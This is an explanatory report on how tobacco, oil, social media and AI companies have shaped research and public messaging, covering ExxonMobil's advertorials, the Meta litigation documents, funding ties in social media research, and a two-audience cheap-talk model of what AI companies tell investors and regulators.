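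| A coming ice age | In 1977, that carbon dioxide would instead cause a "super-interglacial", hotter than any time in at least 150,000 years | In 2001, that in the 1970s "people were concerned about global cooling" |

The remark about cooling was literally true but misleading, since only about 14 percent of the scientific papers from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling. The statement from 2000 is harder to defend, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had already concluded that human activity was affecting global temperatures.

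A 1988 Exxon memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect, which suggests more than an honest disagreement between executives and the company's scientists. The scientists themselves did not particularly emphasise uncertainty. Their average projection had a margin of error of 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for independent researchers.

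The timing of the harm made this strategy easier. Smokers were already dying of lung cancer in 1953, whereas a 1979 Exxon memo warned of "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". Much of the evidence therefore consisted of forecasts, and a company could call the models speculative without disputing any observations. In 1999, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

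Waiting for proof is also a worse policy when the harm is in the future, because the proof may come too late. Warnings that AI will soon accelerate its own development have the same problem. They concern something that has mostly not happened yet, and if they are right, there may be little time to act once everyone agrees.

### The advertorials

From the 1970s, Mobil bought regular space in *The New York Times* for advertorials, which are advertisements written like opinion articles. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 36 of these with 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers and 47 other publications from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their 1999 merger. Oreskes also co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*.

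For each document, they recorded whether the company acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, doubted it, did both, or took no position. They excused documents dated up to 1990 for doubting that the world was warming, and documents dated up to 1995 for doubting that people were the cause, because the IPCC had not yet settled those questions. Both researchers also classified the same 36 documents separately and agreed on the overall position for 89 percent of them.

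Among documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, while 81 percent expressed doubt. The 80 percent figure is based on only 20 internal documents.

The gap was smaller on whether climate change would be serious. Of the 17 internal documents on that question, only six acknowledged serious harm without reservation, and another eight both acknowledged and doubted it. Exxon's scientists were evidently less certain about the harm climate change would do than about its cause.

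### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil cited more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists as proof that it had not hidden its research. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), Supran and Oreskes called this a straw man, because they had accused the company of telling newspaper readers something different from what its scientists had published, not of hiding the research. A typical paper probably reached tens or hundreds of specialists, whereas a newspaper advertorial could reach millions.

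Vijay Swarup, a vice president of the company, challenged the study in more detail. In *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), he objected that it covered less than 3 percent of the advertorials in *The New York Times*. Supran and Oreskes answered that at most 4 percent of the advertorials took any position on climate change, because Mobil also wrote about many other subjects.

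Supran and Oreskes then searched more widely and examined 1,448 advertisements. They found 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position. Of these, 28 (72 percent) expressed doubt and eight (21 percent) acknowledged human-caused climate change. They say the new material strengthened their conclusion. It enlarged the sample, but it also narrowed the gap between doubt and acknowledgment from the original 81 and 12 percent.

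Swarup's better objection was that the study conflated two separate companies. Before the merger, Exxon wrote the internal documents and Mobil placed the advertorials. If Mobil's managers never saw Exxon's memos, a contradiction between the memos and the advertorials does not show that either company was insincere. Supran and Oreskes (2020) argued in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that the merged company inherited responsibility for both. That may be a good legal answer, but it does not establish what people at each company knew.

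Their other evidence is a better answer to the objection. In a 1983 report, Mobil described how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could warm the planet and flood coastal cities, though it also noted "considerable scientific uncertainty". The contradiction also continued after Exxon and Mobil merged into one company. From 2000 to 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position expressed doubt. In 2004, ExxonMobil's scientists published work on how to stabilise carbon dioxide levels, while an advertorial stressed the "debate over climate change".

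Swarup also cited a critical review of the study by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, which he said she had done "at ExxonMobil's request". In their reply, Supran and Oreskes pointed out that he had not mentioned that ExxonMobil paid for the review as part of its defence in court. Readers of a scientific journal should have been told this. The payment does not make Neuendorf wrong, though, and the reply spends far more words on her funding than on her criticisms. Supran and Oreskes also had an interest, since both have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, but they disclosed it in their 2023 paper.

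### The coalition, the 1998 plan and the money

Companies also worked through groups that did not carry their names. In 1991, coal and electricity interests funded the Information Council for the Environment, which tested advertisements in several American towns. According to its strategy papers, the council aimed to reposition global warming "as theory (not fact)".

Oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, a year after governments set up the IPCC. The coalition lobbied against binding limits on emissions. In a briefing for politicians and journalists, it said that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was "not well understood".

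The Global Climate Coalition's own science committee disagreed with the coalition's public position. In 1995, Leonard Bernstein, a Mobil scientist, drafted a primer for the committee which said that the basic science of the greenhouse effect and the potential influence of human emissions were "well established and cannot be denied". The draft also said that nobody could yet predict the size, timing or effects of the warming. It rejected the main alternative theories offered by climate sceptics, but the coalition's leaders had that part removed before they released the primer. This is one of the clearest cases of an industry body contradicting its own experts in public. BP, Shell and Ford left the coalition in the late 1990s, and it closed in 2002.

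In 1998, a group that met at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main American trade association, drafted a communications plan. The group included people from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern Company. Governments had just agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, and the group hoped to keep the United States out of it. In the plan, the group defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, those uncertainties were part of the "conventional wisdom", and supporters of the treaty seemed "out of touch with reality".

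That definition did not depend on what the science turned out to show, and research that reduced the uncertainty would have counted as a setback. The plan leaked to the press within weeks. It is unclear how much of the plan the group carried out, so the document is better evidence of what the group wanted than of what it achieved.

One of the drafters, Steven Milloy, ran The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which Philip Morris had helped create to contest the evidence on second-hand smoke. APCO, the public relations firm that organised the coalition for Philip Morris, had suggested from the start that it also take up other issues, including global warming, so that it would not look like a tobacco front.

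Fred Seitz began distributing research money for R.J. Reynolds in 1979 and later chaired the Marshall Institute, which also had a representative in the 1998 group. Fred Singer wrote a critique of the government's findings on second-hand smoke for a think tank that took tobacco money. In a 1993 advertorial headed "Apocalypse no", Mobil quoted Singer as saying that the net effect of modest warming "may well be beneficial".

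These links show that experienced people carried the methods from one industry to the next, but not that tobacco and oil companies ran a joint campaign. Seitz and Singer also had political reasons for opposing regulation, and might have said much the same without industry money.

In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle used tax records to study the funding of 91 American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed action on climate change. From 2003 to 2010 they had a combined income of just over $900 million a year, of which he could trace an average of $64 million to charitable foundations. A growing share came through funds that let donors stay anonymous.

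Some newspapers wrongly reported the $900 million as annual spending on climate denial. Many of the 91 groups worked mainly on taxes, health care or other subjects, and the tax records do not list their climate spending separately. The totals also do not show how much of the money came from oil and coal companies, or whether it changed anyone's mind. Brulle's study shows that a large network of opponents had stable funding, and that outsiders could identify only part of that funding.

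### From denial to delay

ExxonMobil changed its message in the mid-2000s. Supran and Oreskes found 15 advertorials from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused climate change, but 14 did so only by implication, usually by discussing energy efficiency or new technology. ExxonMobil used the word "risk" in 13 of the 15. It never announced that it had changed its mind, and in three advertorials from 2007 it still stressed how uncertain or complex the science was.

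*Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) used software to compare the wording of 180 company documents and found that the company emphasized climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy. Talking about risk suggests that the harm may never happen, and talking about demand makes customers seem responsible for the emissions. In a 2008 advertorial, for example, ExxonMobil promised to meet the world's growing demand for energy while "addressing the risks posed by rising greenhouse gas emissions".

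Mobil had already argued for delay in 1996, when it warned that a United Nations agreement would cause "severe economic dislocations". Across all years, the company doubted that anyone could solve the problem at an acceptable cost in 45 of the 77 advertorials that took a position on climate change. Only two of 48 peer-reviewed papers expressed the same doubt.

Much of this was ordinary lobbying, but some of it presented the facts selectively. In 2001, ExxonMobil told readers that wind power "generally enjoys tax subsidies" but did not mention the larger subsidies for fossil fuels.

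ExxonMobil was also silent about its scientists' work on carbon budgets, meaning how much carbon people can emit before warming passes a given limit. In studies published from 1982 to 2005, they calculated budgets for keeping warming below 2°C that are consistent with today's estimates. A carbon budget implies that companies may have to leave some of their oil and gas in the ground. Twenty-four of the documents in the 2017 study discuss that risk, but none of the advertorials mentions it.

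Misleading arguments for delaying action on climate change are harder to expose than denial of warming. Anyone can check a claim that the world is not warming against temperature records, but claims that action is premature or too expensive depend partly on values and on guesses about future technology.

### The lawsuits

American states, cities, counties and tribes have sued oil companies for deceiving the public about climate change, usually under state laws on fraud, consumer protection or public nuisance. After nine years of filings, none of these suits had reached trial by September 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). New York's investor-fraud case against ExxonMobil did go to trial, but it concerned what the company told shareholders.

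Several cases moved forward in 2026. In Oregon, Multnomah County (2026) reported that a judge had denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss its suit. The county wants more than $51 billion for harms that include the deadly heatwave of 2021. Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death* reports that a judge in Washington state let the family of Juliana Leon, who died in the same heatwave, proceed against Exxon, Chevron and others. These rulings do not settle whether the claims are true.

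The lawsuits are also producing evidence, though journalists uncovered many of Exxon's best-known memos in 2015 without help from a court. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Massachusetts attorney general's office filed previously undisclosed documents about ExxonMobil's internal deliberations. Prosecutors choose documents that help their case, so these need the same careful reading as the tobacco files.

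On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want oil companies to help pay the costs of climate change. The companies argue that federal law rules out such claims under state law, and the Trump administration has urged the court to end the case (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). The decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar suits continue, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

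After the hearing, Ford thought the outcome was open (*The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane expects a decision in 2027 (*Climate Change on Trial*, 2026). The justices could also find that they don't have jurisdiction yet, which would let the state courts continue. If they side with the companies, many of the suits could end before any jury considers whether the companies deceived the public.

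## Technology companies and research on social media and AI

Tobacco and oil companies had to pay for studies to find out what their products did. A social media company learns much of this by running its service, because its computers record what people see, click and share. Outsiders can study most of these records only if the company lets them. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that controlling these records and funding research lets companies bias a whole field of research without faking a result.

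### How honest studies can mislead

The simplest way to do this is to share evidence selectively. The philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this mathematically in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), based on the tobacco campaign. In their model, scientists want to know which of two options is better. They run studies, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policymakers run no studies, and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist never fakes anything, but passes on independent studies that happen to favour the worse option, or funds new studies and publishes only those that do. In simulations, the scientists could reach the right conclusion while the policymakers, who also followed Bayes' rule, reached the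 opposite one.

Suppose a product raises the chance of an illness from 50% to 55%. An honest study will sometimes find, by luck, that fewer than half of the product's users are ill. This happens much more often in small studies than in large ones, so a funder who can afford to study 1,000 users will get very different results depending on how they divide those users among studies.

| Users in each study | Chance that fewer than half are ill | Misleading studies to expect from 1,000 users |
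|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 26 out of 100 |
| 100 | 13% | One or two out of 10 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Almost certainly none |

Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the product raises the risk to 55% or lowers it to 45%. Each ill user multiplies the odds that the product is harmful by 55/45, and each healthy user multiplies them by 45/55. A study with four ill users and six healthy ones multiplies the odds by (45/55)², or about 0.67. After 26 such studies, the official, whose only mistake is to treat them as the full set, would think the odds were about 34,000 to 1 that the product protects people. All 100 studies, with about 550 ill users, would put the odds at roughly 500 million to 1 that it harms them.

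The trick depends on the harm being hard to detect. If the product made 90% of its users ill, even a study of 10 people would almost never mislead. The trick suited second-hand smoke better than smoking because second-hand smoke has a much smaller effect. It may also suit social media, whose effects on any one person could be small even if its effects on society are large.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many studies a company has left unpublished. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper by Facebook employees who found that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. The ban came during a surge in hate speech in 2020, which then subsided across all platforms, so the ban may have had little to do with the fall. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, and their guess that the company tried some is plausible.

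### Paying for the right questions

A company can also change what a field finds without restricting any researcher or changing anyone's mind. Scientists differ in their methods and interests, and a company can fund the ones whose work tends to suit it. Drug companies did this with medicines for irregular heartbeats, funding scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. Those scientists often became prominent as a result.

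Companies can also fund research that distracts from their product by focusing on other causes of harm. In social media, the usual alternative is to blame users. A study by Facebook argued that users' own choices did more than the company's algorithm to cause polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" that discourage people from sharing false stories. This research is worth having, since people do share false stories and some of the labels may work. The published papers cannot show whether the companies chose it to draw attention away from the design of their platforms.

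*Working the Refs* criticizes Meta for funding research on harmless topics. The report is by the Tech Transparency Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. Between 2018 and 2021, recipients of grants from Instagram, which Meta owns, studied how to warn people who take selfies on cliff edges, how Instagram communities encourage exercise, and how isolation affects astronauts' use of social media. One recipient, Celeste Campos-Castillo, said she was unaware of any strategy behind Meta's funding.

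These grants are weak evidence of distraction, because a company with no intention to distract might fund the same projects. One of the 2018 recipients later co-wrote a Facebook-funded study that found no significant difference in anxiety, depression or loneliness between Instagram users and non-users. Meta presumably welcomed that result, but the study could have found the opposite.

### Control of the data

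Until the mid-2010s, most platforms let academics download large amounts of data. They restricted access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Protecting privacy was a good reason for caution, but the restrictions also made independent research harder. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track posts, and X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

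Researchers who do get data have to trust the company that supplies it. Academics in a programme called Social Science One waited almost two years for Facebook data. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose.

In the most ambitious collaboration, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experimental design, but it said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had no authority to restrict the findings. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the work rigorous and trustworthy. But in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called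 it "independence by permission" and said he did not think others should copy it.

Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. These changed Facebook's normal news feed, which one experiment compared with an alternative. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, this probably explains why people saw less misinformation on the normal feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. Meta had an obvious reason to fight misinformation around an election. It said that it had told the researchers about the changes at the time, but the journal's reviewers and readers did not know about them.

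When the first papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Wagner and some of the researchers strongly disagreed with his account. The studies tested changes lasting weeks or months. They could not show the effects of years of social media use, or what would happen if everybody stopped using it at once.

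A company can also favour the choices in a study's design that suit it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta had used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, *p* < 0.1, in a study of how Facebook benefits well-being. The election researchers used a stricter one. They found that people who left Facebook were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a *p*-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the *p*-value rose to 0.076, so they did not count the result as significant, although it would have met the threshold in the well-being study.

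The two studies had different authors, so the contrast between them doesn't by itself show that the company held only one side to a demanding standard of proof, though it looks that way. The well-being study's standard is the questionable one, because researchers who test many outcomes at once ought to correct for the number of tests, since some results will look significant by chance.

### Ties that readers cannot see

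Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, measured how many prominent papers on social media have ties to technology companies. They collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees. They counted ties that fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

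Of the 295 papers, 49% had at least one such tie, but only 20% gave any sign of one, even in the acknowledgements. So roughly three in five of the papers with ties did not reveal them. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The most common tie was past collaboration, so these figures do not mean that companies paid for half of the research. A paper counted if just one of its authors had once written something with, for example, a Microsoft employee, and only 21% of the authors had any tie. But public records miss a lot of funding. They captured only 14% of the years of company funding that the researchers found on journal editors' CVs.

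Ties to companies were concentrated among the most influential people. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of the papers almost always had a tie. About a third of the academics who edited the papers also had ties, none of which the published papers disclosed. Editors with ties sometimes handled papers by their own recent co-authors, and the researchers found no case of an independent editor doing this.

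The researchers estimate that only one paper in five had no tied author, editor or reviewer. This is the audit's least certain number, because journals rarely name reviewers. The researchers assumed that anonymous reviewers have ties about as often as the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named.

The audit also found signs of distraction. Papers about people sharing misinformation had more ties to companies than average, and papers about how platforms work had fewer. Papers about mental health, the subject of most of the lawsuits, had about as many as expected. The researchers could not tell whether company money had changed anyone's interests or gone to people who already had them. They disclosed their own ties, including Jevin West's work on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018.

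### What Meta's documents show

Much of this evidence is statistical and reveals little about what companies intend, which documents from lawsuits against Meta show more clearly. In filings unredacted in November 2025, American school districts described "Project Mercury", a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen of people who stopped using Facebook. After a week, these people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the districts say that Meta then shut the research down.

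Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. That could be true, since the participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But Meta let academics publish a similar experiment on people who left Facebook before the 2020 election, so it cannot have thought the whole approach worthless. If Meta doubted the result, it could also have published it and explained the flaws.

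On 14 September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* revealed internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emailed senior colleagues to ask whether the company should change how it studied social issues. In the email, which became public in 2026, he wrote that Apple did not seem to study such issues and that "This has worked surprisingly well for them." He also wrote that YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand".

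9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* presents the email as a case for cutting back, though Zuckerberg asked whether Meta should do so and complained that it deserved praise for its research. The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* (2026) also quotes the replies. Javier Olivan, a vice president, thought that continuing was "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting research to areas where problems were already clearly correlated with Meta's products. That limit would have made new problems hard to discover.

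Another executive, Guy Rosen, then listed several options. The most drastic was to disband the teams that studied sensitive topics. The executives recommended a milder option, which was to bring the teams together so that the company could better control who saw their work. When Meta announced the change in December 2021, its head of research said that it would help about 50 researchers collaborate more effectively, according to The Star's *Meta reorganises research department amid scrutiny over findings* (2021). Meta may have had both reasons, but it publicly gave only collaboration, the more flattering one.

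Zuckerberg had noticed that companies have an incentive not to study the harm their products do, because the research creates documents that journalists and lawyers can use against them. AI companies have the same incentive not to measure the dangers of their own models.

Former employees say that lawyers had too much influence over the research that continued. Meta told the US Senate that its lawyers could not approve or reject research projects and never edited results. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, replied that this did not match his or his colleagues' experience. In a 2023 chat reported by MLex (2026), members of Instagram's teen well-being group seemed upset that lawyers had replaced "Teens and parents are worried about social media" with a statement that they "care deeply" about it. The chat is evidence that lawyers softened the company's language, but not that they changed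 research results.

Meta also considered an outside audit of its products. A planning document said the audit could improve users' well-being and help "preempt any regulations", but might reduce the time people spent on the platforms. Egypt Independent reported that Meta never carried it out, though a spokeswoman said the company's own researchers had kept studying users' negative experiences.

The Meta documents released in October 2026 are the closest parallel to the tobacco files. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta aimed to get academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. Like the oil industry's definition of victory in 1998, this goal did not depend on what further research might find, although Meta was entitled to disagree with Haidt and some academics had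 their own reasons to criticise his evidence. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, O'Connor (2026) is more worried by Meta's plans, also in the documents, to shape the design of studies. She had warned about this tactic for years, and co-wrote both the model of selective sharing and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

Meta says that the plaintiffs' lawyers use "cherry-picked quotes" to create a misleading picture, and that many factors affect teenagers' mental health. The first point is fair, because the full email exchange after Haugen's leak looks better for Meta than Zuckerberg's remarks about Apple do on their own. The second is true, but the Tobacco Institute's Fred Panzer made the same argument about smokers' illnesses, and a product can make an illness more common even when the illness has many causes.

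### The trials of 2026

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and failed to warn users of the risks. Meta's share of the damages was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026). Both companies have appealed. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube was not a social media site.

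A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect children from predators, as reported in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In August, a New Mexico court issued a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta, according to the privacy group EPIC.

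The largest case, brought against Meta in federal court by dozens of states, settled eight days after the trial began, when Meta agreed to pay almost $18 billion. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* reports that Meta committed to paying about $12.7 billion of this over ten years. The rest depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits for teenagers and matching the payment. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the deal still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

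IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement* explains that, under the settlement, Meta will share data from consenting users with a new independent foundation that studies teenagers' well-being. An auditor with what the California Attorney General calls "expansive access" will check whether Meta keeps its promises. Researchers will no longer depend entirely on Meta's willingness to share data, though users who agree to share theirs may differ from those who refuse.

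The BMJ's *From tobacco to TikTok* (2026) suggests that these cases could begin the largest wave of public health litigation since the American tobacco settlement of 1998. The science on social media is less settled than the science on smoking was in 1998. Some studies suggest that social media can be addictive, while others find that young people who use it in moderation are better off than those who don't use it. The juries decided whether companies had been negligent or misleading, but none has ruled on whether Meta distorted the science.

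### The Grey Hoodie Project

The best-known comparison between tobacco and AI research, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), predates all of these documents. It is named after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding universities can help technology companies, as it helped tobacco companies, to look responsible, influence universities' decisions, steer researchers' questions, and identify friendly academics.

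Some of their parallels are loose. They compare Zuckerberg's opening remarks to Congress after the Cambridge Analytica scandal to the "Frank Statement" of 1954, because he left out what Facebook had known beforehand. But Zuckerberg admitted that the company "didn't do enough" to prevent harm, whereas the cigarette companies said they believed their products were harmless.

Their figures on funding are more useful. They checked whether computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Many professors did not publish enough information to tell.

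| Professors | Had company funding | Share of those with known funding | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 58% | 39% |

Of the 33 ethics researchers for whom there was enough information, 32 had some financial link to the companies when graduate funding and past jobs were also counted. But professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have company grants than other AI researchers whose funding was known, so these figures are not evidence that companies singled out their critics. The data stop in 2020 and cover only four elite universities.

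Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, because lawsuits had exposed the tobacco companies' files but not yet those of technology companies. Meta's files have now begun to provide evidence of intent for social media, but not for academic research on AI.

### Whether funding implies bias

Many academics reject this argument. They argue that a company has good reasons to pay for excellent research, and that peer reviewers can catch poor work whoever paid for it. They add that the companies have data and computing power that universities lack, so a ban on working with them would leave scientists knowing less. Wagner watched the election project closely and found nothing wrong with the studies themselves. Abdalla and Abdalla agree that most academics are honest, but note that peer review did not solve the problem in medical journals.

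The objection is right about individual studies, and Google ignored it when dismissing a critical group's research because Oracle, a Google rival, had funded the group. But in the model of selective sharing, policymakers come to believe something false even though every study is honest. A study's funding is therefore a reason to ask what other research the funder paid for and did not publish.

One way to test for bias is to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers on the same question, as Barnes and Bero did with reviews of passive smoking. The audit of social media research compared only topics, so it cannot show whether researchers with company ties are more likely to find that social media is harmless.

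### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

A company's own employees have less freedom than academics with grants. Leaked documents show that Google told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers and required researchers working on certain topics to consult its policy and public relations teams.

*WIRED*, citing four unnamed people, reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, partly because the company had become more reluctant to publish work on the harm that AI might do to the economy. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

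Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, he wrote, it should build solutions as well as publish research on the problems. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI shared its research selectively. Nobody accused the company of faking or altering a result. A company that changes its priorities for good reasons might also publish fewer papers on job losses, so outsiders would need to see the unpublished work to tell which happened. The alleged pressure was to make AI look less disruptive, even though OpenAI also sells AI to employers by showing them how much work it can do.

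## Companies that want investors and regulators to believe different things

OpenAI faces the two-audience problem, in which a company gains if one audience believes a claim and loses if another does. Employers who believe that AI can do much of their staff's work will pay for it, while legislators who believe this may restrict it. Cigarette companies seldom had this problem, so the behaviour of companies that did is probably a better guide to what AI companies will do.

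### A model with two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when a speaker in this position will tell the truth. In the paper's economic model, the speaker knows something that two listeners do not and makes a claim about it. Each listener then decides what to do. The claim is "cheap talk", meaning that making it carries no penalty in itself, it does not bind the speaker, and nobody can check it.

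Suppose an AI company knows whether its progress is fast or slow. If investors believe that progress is fast, they give the company more money. This money is worth 10 to the company if progress is fast, but only 5 if it is slow, because a slow company will achieve less with it. If regulators believe that progress is fast, they impose rules that cost the company 6 either way. If both audiences believe that progress is slow, the company gains and loses nothing.

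Whether progress is fast or slow, the company does best in private by telling investors that it is fast, to gain the 10 or the 5, and telling regulators that it is slow, to save the 6. Listeners who understand the company's motives will ignore both claims, so it profits from private talk only if some listeners are naive.

In public, both audiences hear the same claim. A company whose progress is fast gains 10 − 6 = 4 by saying so. A slow company that said "fast" would end up with 5 − 6 = −1, so it does better to say "slow". The audiences can work out that each company does best by telling the truth, so they have good reason to believe what they hear. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". One of their examples is a company that wants credit-rating agencies to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither audience should trust what the company tells it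 privately, but both may be able to trust what it tells them together.

The result depends on how much regulation costs:

| Cost of regulation | Net gain from saying "fast" in public if progress is fast | Net gain from saying "fast" in public if progress is slow | What the company says in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | Always "fast" |
| 6 | 4 | −1 | The truth |
| 12 | −2 | −7 | Always "slow" |

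The tobacco companies were in the bottom row, because admitting the harm would have cost them far more than they could have gained. A small AI start-up that no regulator is watching is probably in the top row. With these numbers, the company is honest in public when regulation costs between 5 and 10, the two amounts it could gain from investors. If slow and fast companies gained the same amount from investors believing in fast progress, that range would shrink to a single point, and the company would almost always make the same claim whether its progress was fast or slow.

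Regulation could also cost a fast company more than a slow one, because rules for very capable AI restrict only companies that have it. Suppose regulation costs a fast company 12 and a slow company 4. The fast company would then lose 2 by saying "fast", while the slow company would gain 1 by saying it. Each would benefit from being mistaken for the other, so listeners could not trust what either said. A law that applies only to the most advanced companies may be sensible, but it gives them a strong reason to look less advanced.

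### When silence pays

Farrell and Gibbons also found that a speaker may prefer to say nothing. In their example, a boss has one promotion and two candidates. If both candidates will stay as long as they have a reasonable chance, the boss can keep them both by not revealing who will get the promotion.

An AI company can do something similar. Suppose that, without further information, investors bet on fast progress because the possible profits are large, while regulators wait for strong evidence before they act. If regulation costs 6, a company making fast progress gets 10 by staying silent and 4 by telling the truth. A company making slow progress gets 5 by staying silent and nothing by telling the truth. Neither company would want to make an honest public statement, even though both audiences would believe it.

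This may fit AI better than the simple version of the model. A company that wants investors and regulators to believe different things only has to avoid publishing a clear number. It doesn't need to lie or fund a misleading study.

### Where the model fails

People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran games of this kind and found that senders passed on more information when the theory allowed for honest communication. Adding a second audience also changed what senders told the first. But real companies differ from the model in several ways.

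Companies' statements to investors and regulators are not always cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of inflation in the 1970s, when American companies could choose how to value the goods they sold. A company that assumed it was selling its oldest goods first reported lower costs and higher profits, so it paid more tax. It puzzled economists that many companies kept this method. One explanation is that they wanted the stock market to see high profits and were willing to pay the tax. This was not cheap talk, because a company's tax bill depends on the profits it reports, whatever tax officials believe.

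AI companies' safety frameworks can have the same effect. A company that declares its model has reached a capability threshold takes on duties under its own policy, even if no regulator believes it. The company might therefore talk freely about how quickly its models are improving but choose its words carefully when it discusses the threshold.

Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, which should make companies more honest. An AI company releases new models often, so customers will soon notice if it has exaggerated, but its claims about its internal research are much harder for them to check.

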